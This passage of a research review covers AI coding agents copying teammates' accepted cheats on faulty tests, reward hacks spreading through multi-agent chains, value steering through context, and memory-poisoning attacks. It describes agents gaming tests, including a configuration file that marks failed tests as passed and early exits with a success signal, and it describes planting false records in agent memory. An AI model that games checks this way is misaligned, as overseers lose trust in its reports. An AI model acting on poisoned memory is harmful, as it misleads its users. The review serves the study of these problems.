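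An accepted cheat also led the other OpenAI models tested, and two small open models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B), to cheat more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and never cheated.

### Approval, method and source

Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted could influence an agent by showing that the system tolerates cheating or by showing how to cheat. Vaid separated these explanations by giving agents either the approval or the cheat alone. The table combines results from three experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

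| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no acceptance sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Acceptance sentence alone | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Cheat with no label and no acceptance sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Cheat labeled accepted, no acceptance sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Cheat with acceptance sentence, no label | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Cheat with both | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The second row supports the permission explanation, because these agents had no cheat to copy. The third row supports the method explanation, because nothing in the record approved of the cheat. The two causes seem to overlap. Agents with both the sentence and the cheat but no label cheated 88% of the time, below the roughly 96% expected if each had added a fixed amount to the log odds of cheating.

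Disapproval reduced copying without stopping it. After reading the line about an audit reversing the acceptance, 68% of agents still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat with the reviewer's label, 59 (34%) cheated. The rate may have been lower because the reviewer now decided which submissions to accept, so passing the tests no longer guaranteed acceptance. Even a rejected cheat shows an agent code that passes the faulty test, which no honest submission does.

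Some agents may also have cheated because they believed the test's expected answer was correct. When the accepted record included a note that the visible test was known to be faulty, cheating fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna. An agent that had believed this would have had less reason to match the expected answer after reading the note. Telling GPT-4.1 that the record was only for information lowered its rate less, from 86% to 80%.

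The unattributed snippet is the clearest test of whether seeing a method of cheating leads agents to cheat, and its effect was modest. It raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and naming an accepted teammate as its author made no difference. How the code was written seems to matter more. In another experiment, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by real agents and 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. This may be because a real agent's cheat looks more like code the model would write itself, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

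To test whether the source of a cheat matters, Vaid presented the same cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the teammate's cheat, and 72 of 84 copied their own. If agents copied mainly to stay consistent with what they had already done, they should have copied their own cheat more often than the teammate's.

Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning as their reason for copying. Vaid gives more weight to the label experiments, because written reasoning can leave out what caused a model's behavior. Vaid also found some evidence inside a model by training a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's hidden states, to recognize when Llama-3.1-8B had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49 and the same cheat without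 labels scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the label's contribution is uncertain. The unlabeled cheat produced much of the shift, perhaps because the model treats any visible cheat as a sign of permission, or because the probe partly detects cheating code itself.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) supports the permission explanation, because its agents didn't need to learn how to break the rule. It tested twelve models as purchasing assistants. A regulation required an environmental certificate for large purchases, and suppliers that had one charged nearly twice as much as the others, so an agent could break the rule just by recommending a cheaper supplier. When audits were unlikely and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast followed the rule 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 12%. News that another company had been fined raised these rates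 to 92% and 80%. News that another agent had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok. Hearing what happened to others can therefore change an agent's behavior without teaching it a method, but news of impunity had a less consistent effect than news of punishment.

### Whether cheating carries over to a new problem

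An agent that copies a cheat on one problem may go on to cheat on others. Vaid tested this by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. When the second problem followed in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The second problem had a different faulty test, so these agents could not simply paste the old cheat and must have carried over a strategy, or a belief about what the system allowed.

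In a second version, a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and the rates were 39% and 32%. The weights were the same in every condition, so any carry-over had to come through the text. The original conversation still contained the teammate's cheat, its label and usually the agent's own imitation of it, but the notes left out most of this. Exposure to the cheat had therefore not given the model a lasting tendency, and most of the effect disappeared once that text was removed.

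The experiment doesn't show which part of the conversation mattered. The agents may have kept following the teammate's example, or they may have imitated their own first cheat, much as some models continued an inherited drift from their goal. An agent memory that stores whole trajectories would preserve both the cheat and the fact that it was accepted, so it might pass the behavior on to later agents much better than the notes in this experiment did.

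### Warnings and larger networks

Honest agents could discourage copying by posting a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. When the record contained an unlabeled cheat, one warning reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. A message from the cheater endorsing the cheat had no effect (53 of 84 cheated), perhaps because the code already showed that the method worked. When the record showed six teammates, including one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two.

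Warnings were less effective when the record labeled the cheat as accepted. After the same chat message, 82% of agents cheated with that label, compared with 20% without it. Vaid recommends warning a team before the system accepts a cheat. This is plausible, but the experiment compared accepted cheats with unlabeled ones and didn't vary whether agents read the warning or the acceptance first.

Warnings worked better in chat messages than in the record. When an honest agent's decision to abort appeared as a note above its code in the record, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. The chat messages may have worked better because they came after the record, closer to the point where the agent had to act, or because they named the rule directly.

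Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating would spread. Each agent worked on one problem for several rounds and saw the unlabeled code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12% after three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

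The planted agent had only six neighbors, so direct copying from it can explain only a small part of the 11% in the first round. Vaid noticed that some agents had cheated before any neighbor did and ran a separate experiment to find out why. Team size made no difference. With an empty record, at most 2 of about 160 agents cheated, whether in teams of 7 or 256. But when agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, even though they saw no cheating code to copy. Those agents may have concluded that an honest program could not pass.

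Cheating spread on only one of the two problems used in the networks. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The networks show that a cheat can spread without official approval, but not how often that would happen across different tasks.

### Copying from models trained to cheat

In the faulty-test experiments, the original cheats mostly came from standard models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, instead began with models that had learned to cheat in training. They trained small open models first on invented documents about weaknesses in testing software, then on ordinary conversations, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing tests on hard programming problems. The tests had the weaknesses described in the documents, and the models learned to exploit them instead of solving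 the problems.

Two of the trained models supplied code to clean models, which had not had this training. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, usually added a configuration file that made failed tests count as passed. The other, based on Gemma 3 12B, usually ended the test run early with a success signal. The clean model read three, five or ten of these programs, which were presented as its team's earlier submissions and marked as having passed the tests. The programs were for other problems, so the clean model could not reuse their answers. It was told to solve the new problem but was not forbidden to cheat.

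Hu and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it contained a known exploit, passed the vulnerable tests and failed a stricter check. They inspected 400 programs by hand and confirmed all of them. The table shows adoption after ten examples. The last column covers only problems where the model's first attempt failed, after which it saw the error report and could revise its code for up to eight rounds.

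| Model reading the code | First attempt, configuration file (%) | First attempt, early exit (%) | After a failed attempt, configuration file (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 19.1 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4 | 1.4 | 59.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
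| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 24.9 |

The other six models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, hacked in at most 0.6% of first attempts. Code from source models trained with only the documents or only the reinforcement learning almost never led to hacks, so ordinary team code in this format was not enough to cause hacking.

Adding more examples affected some models much more than others. With the configuration file, Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 51.5% after three examples to 84.9% after ten, while Claude Opus 5's rose from 15.1% to 17.4%. The form of the hack also mattered. Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file looks like reusable test equipment, whereas a bare command to exit looks unrelated to the problem. Some models may therefore have copied the file without fully recognizing it as a cheat.

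The hacks also spread less readily through a shared memory in which both agents recorded their attempts and results. Claude Opus 4.7 again had the highest rate for the configuration file, at 28.7%. The memory also held the clean model's own attempts, so the model had examples other than the hacks to follow.

### When hacks multiply

A hack would not spread far if each agent passed it on less often than it received it. Hu and colleagues tested this with transmission chains. The trained model took part only at the start of each chain, where an agent read the model's programs and then wrote its own. A second agent read the first agent's passing programs and wrote its own, and so on for six steps.

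On the full set of problems, honest programs generally diluted the hacks. But on problems that a given model solved in at most half of its attempts, hacks persisted in several chains, and the early-exit hack became more common in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains. Later agents in those chains embedded the exit in otherwise normal code and justified it in comments more often and more persuasively.

These altered programs led other agents to hack more often than the originals did. After ten examples, Qwen3-235B hacked in 15.6% of first attempts when the code came from the trained Gemma model and in 87.1% when it came from the sixth agent in a Gemini chain. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate rose from 18.6% to 43.8%. For GPT-5.5, it rose only from 0.0% to 1.4%.

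The condition for growth follows from a simple count. Suppose a small share *x* of one agent's passing programs are hacks, and the next agent reads *k* of those programs. The chance that exactly one of them is a hack is about *kx*. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that the agent writes a hack after reading one, and assume that it never does so after reading none. It then produces about $kx\theta_1$ hacks per attempt. Let $u_0$ be the probability that it writes a passing program after reading only honest ones. Since nearly all its passing programs are still honest, the new share of hacks is approximately

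$$x_{t+1} \approx R\,x_t, \qquad R = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Hacks spread when *R* is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent reads five programs and, when one of them is a hack, copies it 10% of the time. If the agent solves 40% of the problems honestly, *R* is 1.25, and hacks grow from 4% of programs to 5% in one step. If it solves 80%, *R* is 0.625, and hacks fall to 2.5%. A model can therefore spread hacks on hard problems and eliminate them on easy ones, even if it copies a single hack equally often on both.

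The estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro fit this account. On hard problems, *R* was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked code included a justification and below 1 when it didn't. The share of hacks in the model's chains rose sharply between the second and third steps, as justifications became common.

In a better test, Hu and colleagues changed the dilution directly by mixing extra honest solutions into the programs passed along these chains. They calculated that hacks should stop growing when these solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. The hacks multiplied when no honest solutions were added, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. This is good evidence that a shortage of honest successes helped sustain the hacks. However, the formula applies only while hacks are rare, so an *R* below 1 does not rule out growth once they are common.

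A reviewer can also bring *R* below 1 by rejecting hacks more often than honest work. If it accepts a share $a_H$ of hacks and $a_N$ of other passing programs, the new factor is

$$R_{\text{reviewed}} = R\,\frac{a_H}{a_N}$$

For example, accepting 20% of hacks and 90% of other programs would lower *R* from 3.40 to about 0.76. This assumes that later agents never see the rejected programs. In Vaid's experiment with an AI reviewer, the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and a third of the agents that saw them also cheated. Labeling a hack as rejected without removing it from the record therefore protects less than the formula implies. Reviewers can be influenced too, and most of those in Hu and colleagues' tests accepted more hacks when they could see that the program had passed the vulnerable tests.

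The formula doesn't hold for the faulty-test problems. No correct program can pass them, so $u_0$ is zero and honest work can't dilute the accepted cheats. Agents also sometimes cheated on these problems without having seen a cheat, which the formula assumes never happens.

### Why different models copied in the two studies

The two studies seem to rank the model families in opposite orders. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, while every OpenAI model tested did. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied a hack on its first attempt, while Claude Opus 4.7 usually did. But the studies had no frontier models in common, and their designs differed in several ways.

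| | Vaid | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can an honest program pass? | No | Yes, though the problems are hard |
| Rule against cheating | In every prompt | None |
| Example comes from | The same problem | Other problems |
| Examples in view | One in most tests | Three, five or ten |
| Testing before submission | Allowed | Not on the first attempt |
| What counts as cheating | Any forbidden way of passing the faulty test | Three ways of interfering with the testing software |

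The task probably explains much of the difference for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 had little need for a hack if it expected to solve the problem, but after a failed attempt its hacking rate rose from 0.4% to 24.9%. Failure alone doesn't explain the rise, because the rate after failures with the early-exit examples was only 3.9%. Once honest work had failed, GPT-5.5 apparently made use of an example it had ignored at first. Honest work always fails on the faulty-test problems. Zhong and colleagues also found that the task had a large effect when there were no examples to copy. GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of short programming problems with one altered test and on 76% of larger repair tasks with the same kind of alteration.

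How the task was presented could explain part of the difference for Claude. Claude Opus 4.7 had no rule against hacking, while Claude Opus 5.5 had an explicit one and an approved way to stop. Such instructions can have a large effect. On problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and report flawed tests instead of trying to pass them. With the same change, OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time. But the rule can't explain why OpenAI's models copied more in Vaid's experiments, because those experiments included it.

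Model version matters too. Given the same code and instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 84.9% of first attempts and Claude Opus 5 on 17.4%. A further decline in Claude Opus 5.5 would fit Vaid's result. The pattern is less consistent for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 and three versions of GPT-5.6 copied the cheat in Vaid's experiments, and GPT-5.5 falls between them in the series. Unless GPT-5.5 is unusual, its low rate has more to do with the task than with its version.

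The purchasing experiments are another reason not to expect one ranking of models to hold under every pressure. Okamoto and colleagues found that overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% and that different pressures affected different models. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt phrased the regulation as a requirement, but only 34% of the time when the researchers added a small fine with a low chance of an audit. GPT-OSS-120B always complied in both conditions.

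Lack of ability is unlikely to explain the behavior of the models at the center of the disagreement. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in every case where it could see an accepted cheat, and GPT-5.5 showed after failed attempts that it could write the hack. Weaker models may seem honest because they fail to notice the method. Llama 3.3 70B never copied the configuration-file hack from code on its first attempt. But when the trained model wrote a plan for it to carry out, Llama produced hacks on 16% of problems in a single attempt, and on 41% when both models could revise their work.

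## Setting an agent's values through its context

If examples in its context can lead an agent to cheat, they may also be able to improve its priorities. A developer who wants an agent to put customers' privacy ahead of speed can train it to do so or add text to its context. The text can state the value or show decisions that reflect it, and it can come from a standing file that the agent's software loads when needed. One common kind of standing file, called a skill, contains instructions for a type of work and sometimes examples.

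*Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) argues for setting values through the context because training gives every user the same fixed values. A prompt can be tailored to the people in a conversation and the norms of the situation, and it works even when nobody can retrain the model.

Most studies of this kind use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighboring values, such as power and achievement, serve similar goals, while opposite values, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), tend to conflict.

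### Stating a value

Abbo and Belpaeme had an older 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. One prompt asked only for a short reply, and the other also asked that the reply align with a named value. A classifier checked each reply for the value. Naming the value raised the average score from 0.57 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewarded adding or keeping the value. The gain was largest for self-direction (0.39 to 0.85) and smallest for conformity (0.44 to 0.54). However, the classifier's accuracy on its own test data ranged from 51% to 82%, depending on the value. Abbo and Belpaeme also deliberately chose a model without safety training, and a safety-trained model might have resisted some of the values.

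In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on dilemmas such as a government proposing total surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. GPT-4o scored how far each response acted on each value. The researchers then told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as a person governed by a single supreme principle, once for each of the ten values. The named value ranked first in all 20 cases. Two of the values had already ranked first, but power rose from ninth place in GPT-5.2 and tenth in Qwen3-Max.

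Such an extreme instruction shows what a model can express on request, but a milder one may have less effect. Zhang and colleagues assigned all ten models roles that supported or opposed a value, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist in the surveillance case. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the supporting role raised the value's score above the neutral level and the opposing role lowered it.

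An instruction can make a model prioritize power in its decisions without making it praise power. GPT-4o also scored how responses treated each value, from −2 for criticizing it to +2 for defending it. When Zhang and colleagues invited the models to praise power and conformity, the average scores were still slightly negative, at −0.06 and −0.11. When they invited criticism, all ten models criticized six of the values, including achievement and tradition, but none criticized self-direction or universalism.

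The size of the change also varies between models. In *ValueFlow*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told ten models to respond as someone who endorses or rejects a given value, either strongly or slightly. They tested 32 values on 500 prompts. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4 changed a lot in both directions, while Claude-4 and Phi-4 changed little, especially when told to reject a value such as benevolence.

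Kim and colleagues measured these changes by having a model rank each response among reference texts. Direct ratings were unreliable because different models gave the same text scores of opposite sign 48% of the time. Ranking reduced such disagreements to 29%, which is still high. Most of these studies use a language model as the judge, so small differences in their results should be interpreted with caution.

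### Showing decisions that express it

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) used exemplars to steer four models. The prompt's prefix states that the decisions below consistently reinforce or suppress a certain value. It also defines the value, lists aspects of it and describes the pattern in the decisions. Two, four or eight exemplars follow, each with a situation, a possible action, and the statement "I chose to take the action" or its opposite. The model then judges a new action on a five-point scale.

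Chen and Shen converted these judgments into a score between −1 and 1 for each value and defined the gain as the change in the target value's score. The gain depended heavily on the model and the value. With eight examples, the gain for suppressing hedonism was 0.83 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but 0.06 in GPT-4o-mini. When the prefix was meant to suppress stimulation, GPT-4o-mini moved toward it instead, with a gain of −0.14.

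The number of exemplars made little difference. Averaged over the four models and four target values, the gain was 0.23 with two exemplars, 0.24 with four and 0.26 with eight. Most of the gain may have come from the first two exemplars, just as the first accepted cheat had most of the effect in Vaid's experiments. Or it may have come from the definition, which was in every version of the prefix. Testing the definition without exemplars would distinguish these explanations.

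Kim and colleagues came closer to comparing the two methods by replacing the statement about the value with three short texts that expressed it at the intended strength. The same models were still the easiest to steer, but the largest changes shrank. The texts expressed a person's outlook and didn't answer the kind of question the model faced, so examples of decisions might work better.

### Side effects on other values

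Steering one value can move others. Chen and Shen's main measure, the "tax" in their title, captures how closely the changes in different values go together. For each test case, they calculated how much each value's score changed, and then correlated these changes for every pair of values. With $r_{uw}$ as the correlation between values *u* and *w*, the tax for ten values is

$$\text{tax} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\sqrt{\sum_{u \neq w} r_{uw}^2}$$

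The sum must exclude each value's correlation with itself, because otherwise the tax could never fall below 1. In the main prompting experiments, the tax ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. Because the sum has 90 terms, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04. The tax also hardly depended on how well the steering worked. It was 0.13 both for Gemini's gain of 0.83 and for GPT-4o-mini's gain of 0.06. Comparing two runs without steering would show how much of the tax comes from random variation.

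In one case where steering went wrong, a crowded community center was holding a free health fair. Before steering, the model guided families to the services and offered to watch their children. After four exemplars that suppressed power, it waited quietly and avoided directing anyone. The exemplars were meant to make it less domineering, but they also made it less helpful. Chen and Shen picked such cases because the change was large, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

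Developers may also want to set several values at once. Kim and colleagues gave models targets for five values and found that the one with the strongest positive target dominated the result. Negative targets mostly weakened a value without reversing it. When a model was told to strongly value universalism and strongly reject benevolence, universalism usually prevailed and kept benevolence near neutral.

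### Changing the weights instead

Chen and Shen also trained one of their models, Qwen3-4B, toward the same targets. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce chosen answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer one answer over another. The table compares the gains. Each training figure is an average over several points in the run, except the one for supervised fine-tuning on hedonism, which comes from a single point.

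| Target | Prefix with eight exemplars | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce security | 0.16 | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Suppress power | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Suppress hedonism | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Suppress stimulation | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The prefix did at least as well as training on every target, and both kinds of training moved security in the wrong direction. Averaging over a run understates what training can achieve, since the best DPO result for power was 0.125, and better data or longer training might also have helped. Still, changing the weights is not necessarily the stronger method. Kim and colleagues also found that activation steering gave only limited control over a model's values.

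### Working habits

An agent's values matter less to its user if they change only what it writes and not how it works. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, identified 23 working habits, such as when an agent asks the user questions and whether it states its assumptions. They recorded 18 models doing each of 86 everyday tasks three times, and a language model labeled each agent's behavior on every habit.

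The researchers then told two Gemma 4 models to adopt their rarest behavior for each habit. On average, the frequency of that behavior rose from 3.6% to 23.0% in the 31-billion-parameter model and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the 12-billion-parameter model. The table shows six of the habits in the larger model.

| Requested behavior concerns | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decorative symbols | 16.5 | 98.4 |
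| Guidance on next steps | 0.3 | 45.0 |
| When to search the web | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| Handling missing information | 1.6 | 11.6 |
| Showing sources for claims | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Narrating the process | 0.6 | 2.7 |

A plain instruction therefore failed more than three quarters of the time on average, whereas Zhang and colleagues' instruction always put the named value first. Song and colleagues' test was harder, because they chose the behaviors that each model showed least, while a value can come first in a ranking even if many responses hardly express it. Narrating the process barely changed, although it also consists of writing, so the results don't establish that instructions change the text of an answer more easily than the steps that lead to it. The habits that were hard to change in one Gemma model were usually hard to change in the other, with a correlation of 0.91.

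Training did not bring the habits of another model either. Song and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma on trajectories from Claude Opus 5, whose habits differed most from Gemma's. They measured the similarity between two models as

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{23}\sum_{k=1}^{23} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell} \left|p_{k\ell} - q_{k\ell}\right|$$

Here $p_{k\ell}$ and $q_{k\ell}$ are the shares of trajectories in which each model shows behavior $\ell$ on habit *k*. Two models with identical habits score 1. Gemma's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.607 after DPO, so training did not make Gemma work more like Opus. Its similarity to the original Gemma was 0.908 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.932 after DPO. The experiment used one small model and a modest amount of data. Song and colleagues did not test whether placing Opus trajectories in the context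 would have worked better.

Models don't describe their own habits accurately enough for their answers to replace observing their behavior. When 14 models chose descriptions of their own typical behavior, their choices matched their most common behavior on 51% of the habits, compared with 33% for random guessing.

### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, compared what models choose in answer to questions with what they do as agents. They built 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict, without telling the agent about the conflict. Each task comes with two model trajectories, one favoring each value. A language model scores the agent's actions against a list of signs of each value. To turn the results of many conflicts into a ranking, the researchers estimate a strength θ for each value, such that value *v* wins over value *u*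 with probability

$$P(v \text{ over } u) = \frac{\theta_v}{\theta_v + \theta_u}$$

When Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, the models' priorities differed markedly between the two formats. Part of the difference may come from what the model notices, since a multiple-choice question lists the options while an agent has to discover them. Either way, questionnaire answers poorly predict which value an agent will act on.

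The software around the model also affected its values. Dong and colleagues ran three models in a plain ReAct loop and in three full agent systems (Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw). Conformity ranked seventh of ten values for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the plain loop and second in OpenClaw. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 on a ten-point scale but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. The software's effect therefore depended on the model, much as an exemplar's effect does.

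Dong and colleagues consider these effects comparable to the differences between model families, but their method makes the software's effects look larger relative to those differences. They compare changes in single values with differences between the models' average scores, and averaging hides large differences between models on individual values. In the plain loop, for instance, respect for authority scored 2.09 in Gemini 3 Flash and 7.80 in Grok 4.20.

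The researchers then tried to make each model rank five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) in an order as different as possible from its usual one. With a prompt, the models put an average of 1.3 values in the correct position, compared with 3.7 with a skill. A random order would get one right on average, so by this measure the prompt had little effect.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a skill, because the prompts ran in the plain loop and the skills ran in the three agent systems, with only the best system counted for each model. Luck in choosing the best of three doesn't explain the result, since the best of three random orders would get about 1.8 values right, but the system itself may have contributed. The advantage also varied by model. GPT-5.4 went from no values in the right position with a prompt to the whole order with a skill, and Kimi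 K2.5 went from one to three. The averages imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three right with either method. A fair test would put the same text in a prompt and in a skill within one system.

### Changes of stance after reading

Context can also change a model's values unintentionally, even when it contains no example to follow. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had six models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Before and after reading, the models answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control, and did tasks in which their choice of action implied a position. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and 23.3% of its actions, while GPT-5 changed 13.5% and 10.1%. Grok had the text only in its context, and its weights did not change, although AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary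 by the study's lead researcher, describes it as having been "trained" on the text.

Some of these changes canceled out, so GPT-5's net shift was much smaller than the share of its answers that changed. Its answers moved 7.2 percentage points toward conservative positions after conservative texts and 1.4 points toward progressive ones after progressive texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0% of its answers but 25.6% of its actions, so checking only its stated opinions would have missed much of the effect.

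To find out which parts of the text mattered, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. When Grok read a selection of conservative texts, its answers on ten topics shifted 90% of the time, and masking the 200 most relevant sentences did not change that rate. The researchers infer that the broader framing of the text matters more than specific information about the topic. But when Grok read only the ten most relevant sentences, its answers shifted 77% of the time. A few relevant sentences thus seem nearly enough to produce the full effect, but not necessary for it, perhaps because a long book conveys the same outlook throughout.

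Much shorter texts can also influence decisions. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave eight models everyday choices between a more and a less cautious option. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the less cautious option 50% of the time with no extra text and 0.5% after reading an account of things going wrong. Because a model might reasonably treat such an account as evidence, the researchers also asked five open models to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and added reviews of features that weren't on the list. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of picking it by 19 percentage points, and criticism raised it by 17. Whether a review mentioned the product mattered far more than whether the review was positive, which resembles how tokens become more likely just by appearing in the context.

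A reminder to read critically reduced the effect of the negative accounts by about 37% but didn't reduce the effect of the positive ones. When the models received the texts as tool results, four of five still shifted in the expected direction. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) reports that persuading an agent about one subject can change how it works on an unrelated task, even when its final output looks the same.

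### Whether to rely on the context

Supporters of context steering can point out that it takes little effort, anyone can inspect it, and it is easy to reverse. The evidence for the first point is good. A few lines of text moved Qwen3-4B's values at least as far as training did, and a short safety-first instruction undid most of the effect of bad examples on Gemini 3 Pro.

A developer can read every word of a skill, which nobody can do with a set of weights, but reading a text doesn't reveal how it will affect a particular model. Few people would expect a bad review to promote a product, or exemplars against domineering behavior to stop an agent from helping at a health fair. Developers therefore have to test the text on the model and software they plan to use.

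Reversing a value set through context works best when the agent starts with a fresh context. In a long context, changing one part may not be enough, because the agent's earlier steps still reflect the old value. Some models kept pursuing the old goal after Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt, and compressing the history did not reliably fix drift in *ContextEcho*. An agent may also have saved its earlier decisions to memory, where they can still influence it after the original text is removed.

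The main objection to context steering is that bad examples can undo the values that good examples set. Chen and Shen's prefix, for instance, can reinforce a value or suppress it using the same template. Skills have the same weakness. If a skill can give GPT-5.4 an entirely new order of values, a tampered skill can too. An attacker who plants records in an agent's memory would also be exploiting the agent's sensitivity to its context.

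But this objection holds only if models respond equally to good and bad influence, and some don't. Claude-4 and Phi-4 resisted instructions to reject benevolence more than instructions to value it. Their benevolence scores had plenty of room to fall, so the limits of the scale don't explain the difference. Ackerman and Panickssery deliberately produced a similar asymmetry by training a model to ignore harmful examples while still learning from harmless ones. Developers can therefore set values through the context more safely when training limits which values the context can change. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, the two models that best resisted bad instructions were also among the hardest to steer toward good values.

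## Poisoned records in an agent's memory

Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful items in an agent's memory so that the agent later retrieves and acts on them. The attacker usually needs no access to the memory itself. An email, web page or shared document that the agent reads during ordinary work can be enough, because the agent's software may save part of the text. The saved item can then go unused for weeks, until the user asks for something related to it.

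### Three conditions

For such an attack to succeed, the memory has to store the false item (*S*), the software has to retrieve it for a later task (*R*), and the agent has to act on it (*A*). The chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(S) \times P(R \mid S) \times P(A \mid S, R)$$

The first factor depends on how the model or its software selects what to save, and the second on how the software searches the memory. Only the last factor can involve copying, so a high success rate is weak evidence that agents imitate what they retrieve, unless a study measured that factor separately.

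Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, did this for six models. They hid text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents to make an assistant save a false statement about its user. The statement was meant to change what the assistant says in 500 cases and what an agent does in 200. They tested the other two conditions in new conversations, without the document. For these tests they put the false statements into the memory themselves, because some models rarely saved them. The table gives percentages for the statements meant to change an agent's actions, in tasks related to those statements.

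| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Used when in context | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 | 79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 | 69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 95 | 80 | 67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95 | 89 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 | 4 |

In unrelated tasks, the software retrieved the false item only 13–18% of the time. If a memory stores 96% of false items and the agent acts on 60% of those it reads, the attack succeeds about 55% of the time at a 96% retrieval rate, but about 9% of the time at a 15% rate.

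Neither figure describes a model in the table. The 60% comes from Claude, which stored so few of these items that its product is only 4%. The models that stored more than 90% also acted on about 80%, so their products are well above 55%. The 9% is too high because agents were also less willing to act on an item unrelated to the task. They did so only 6–17% of the time, and replacing 60% with 12% lowers the result to under 2%.

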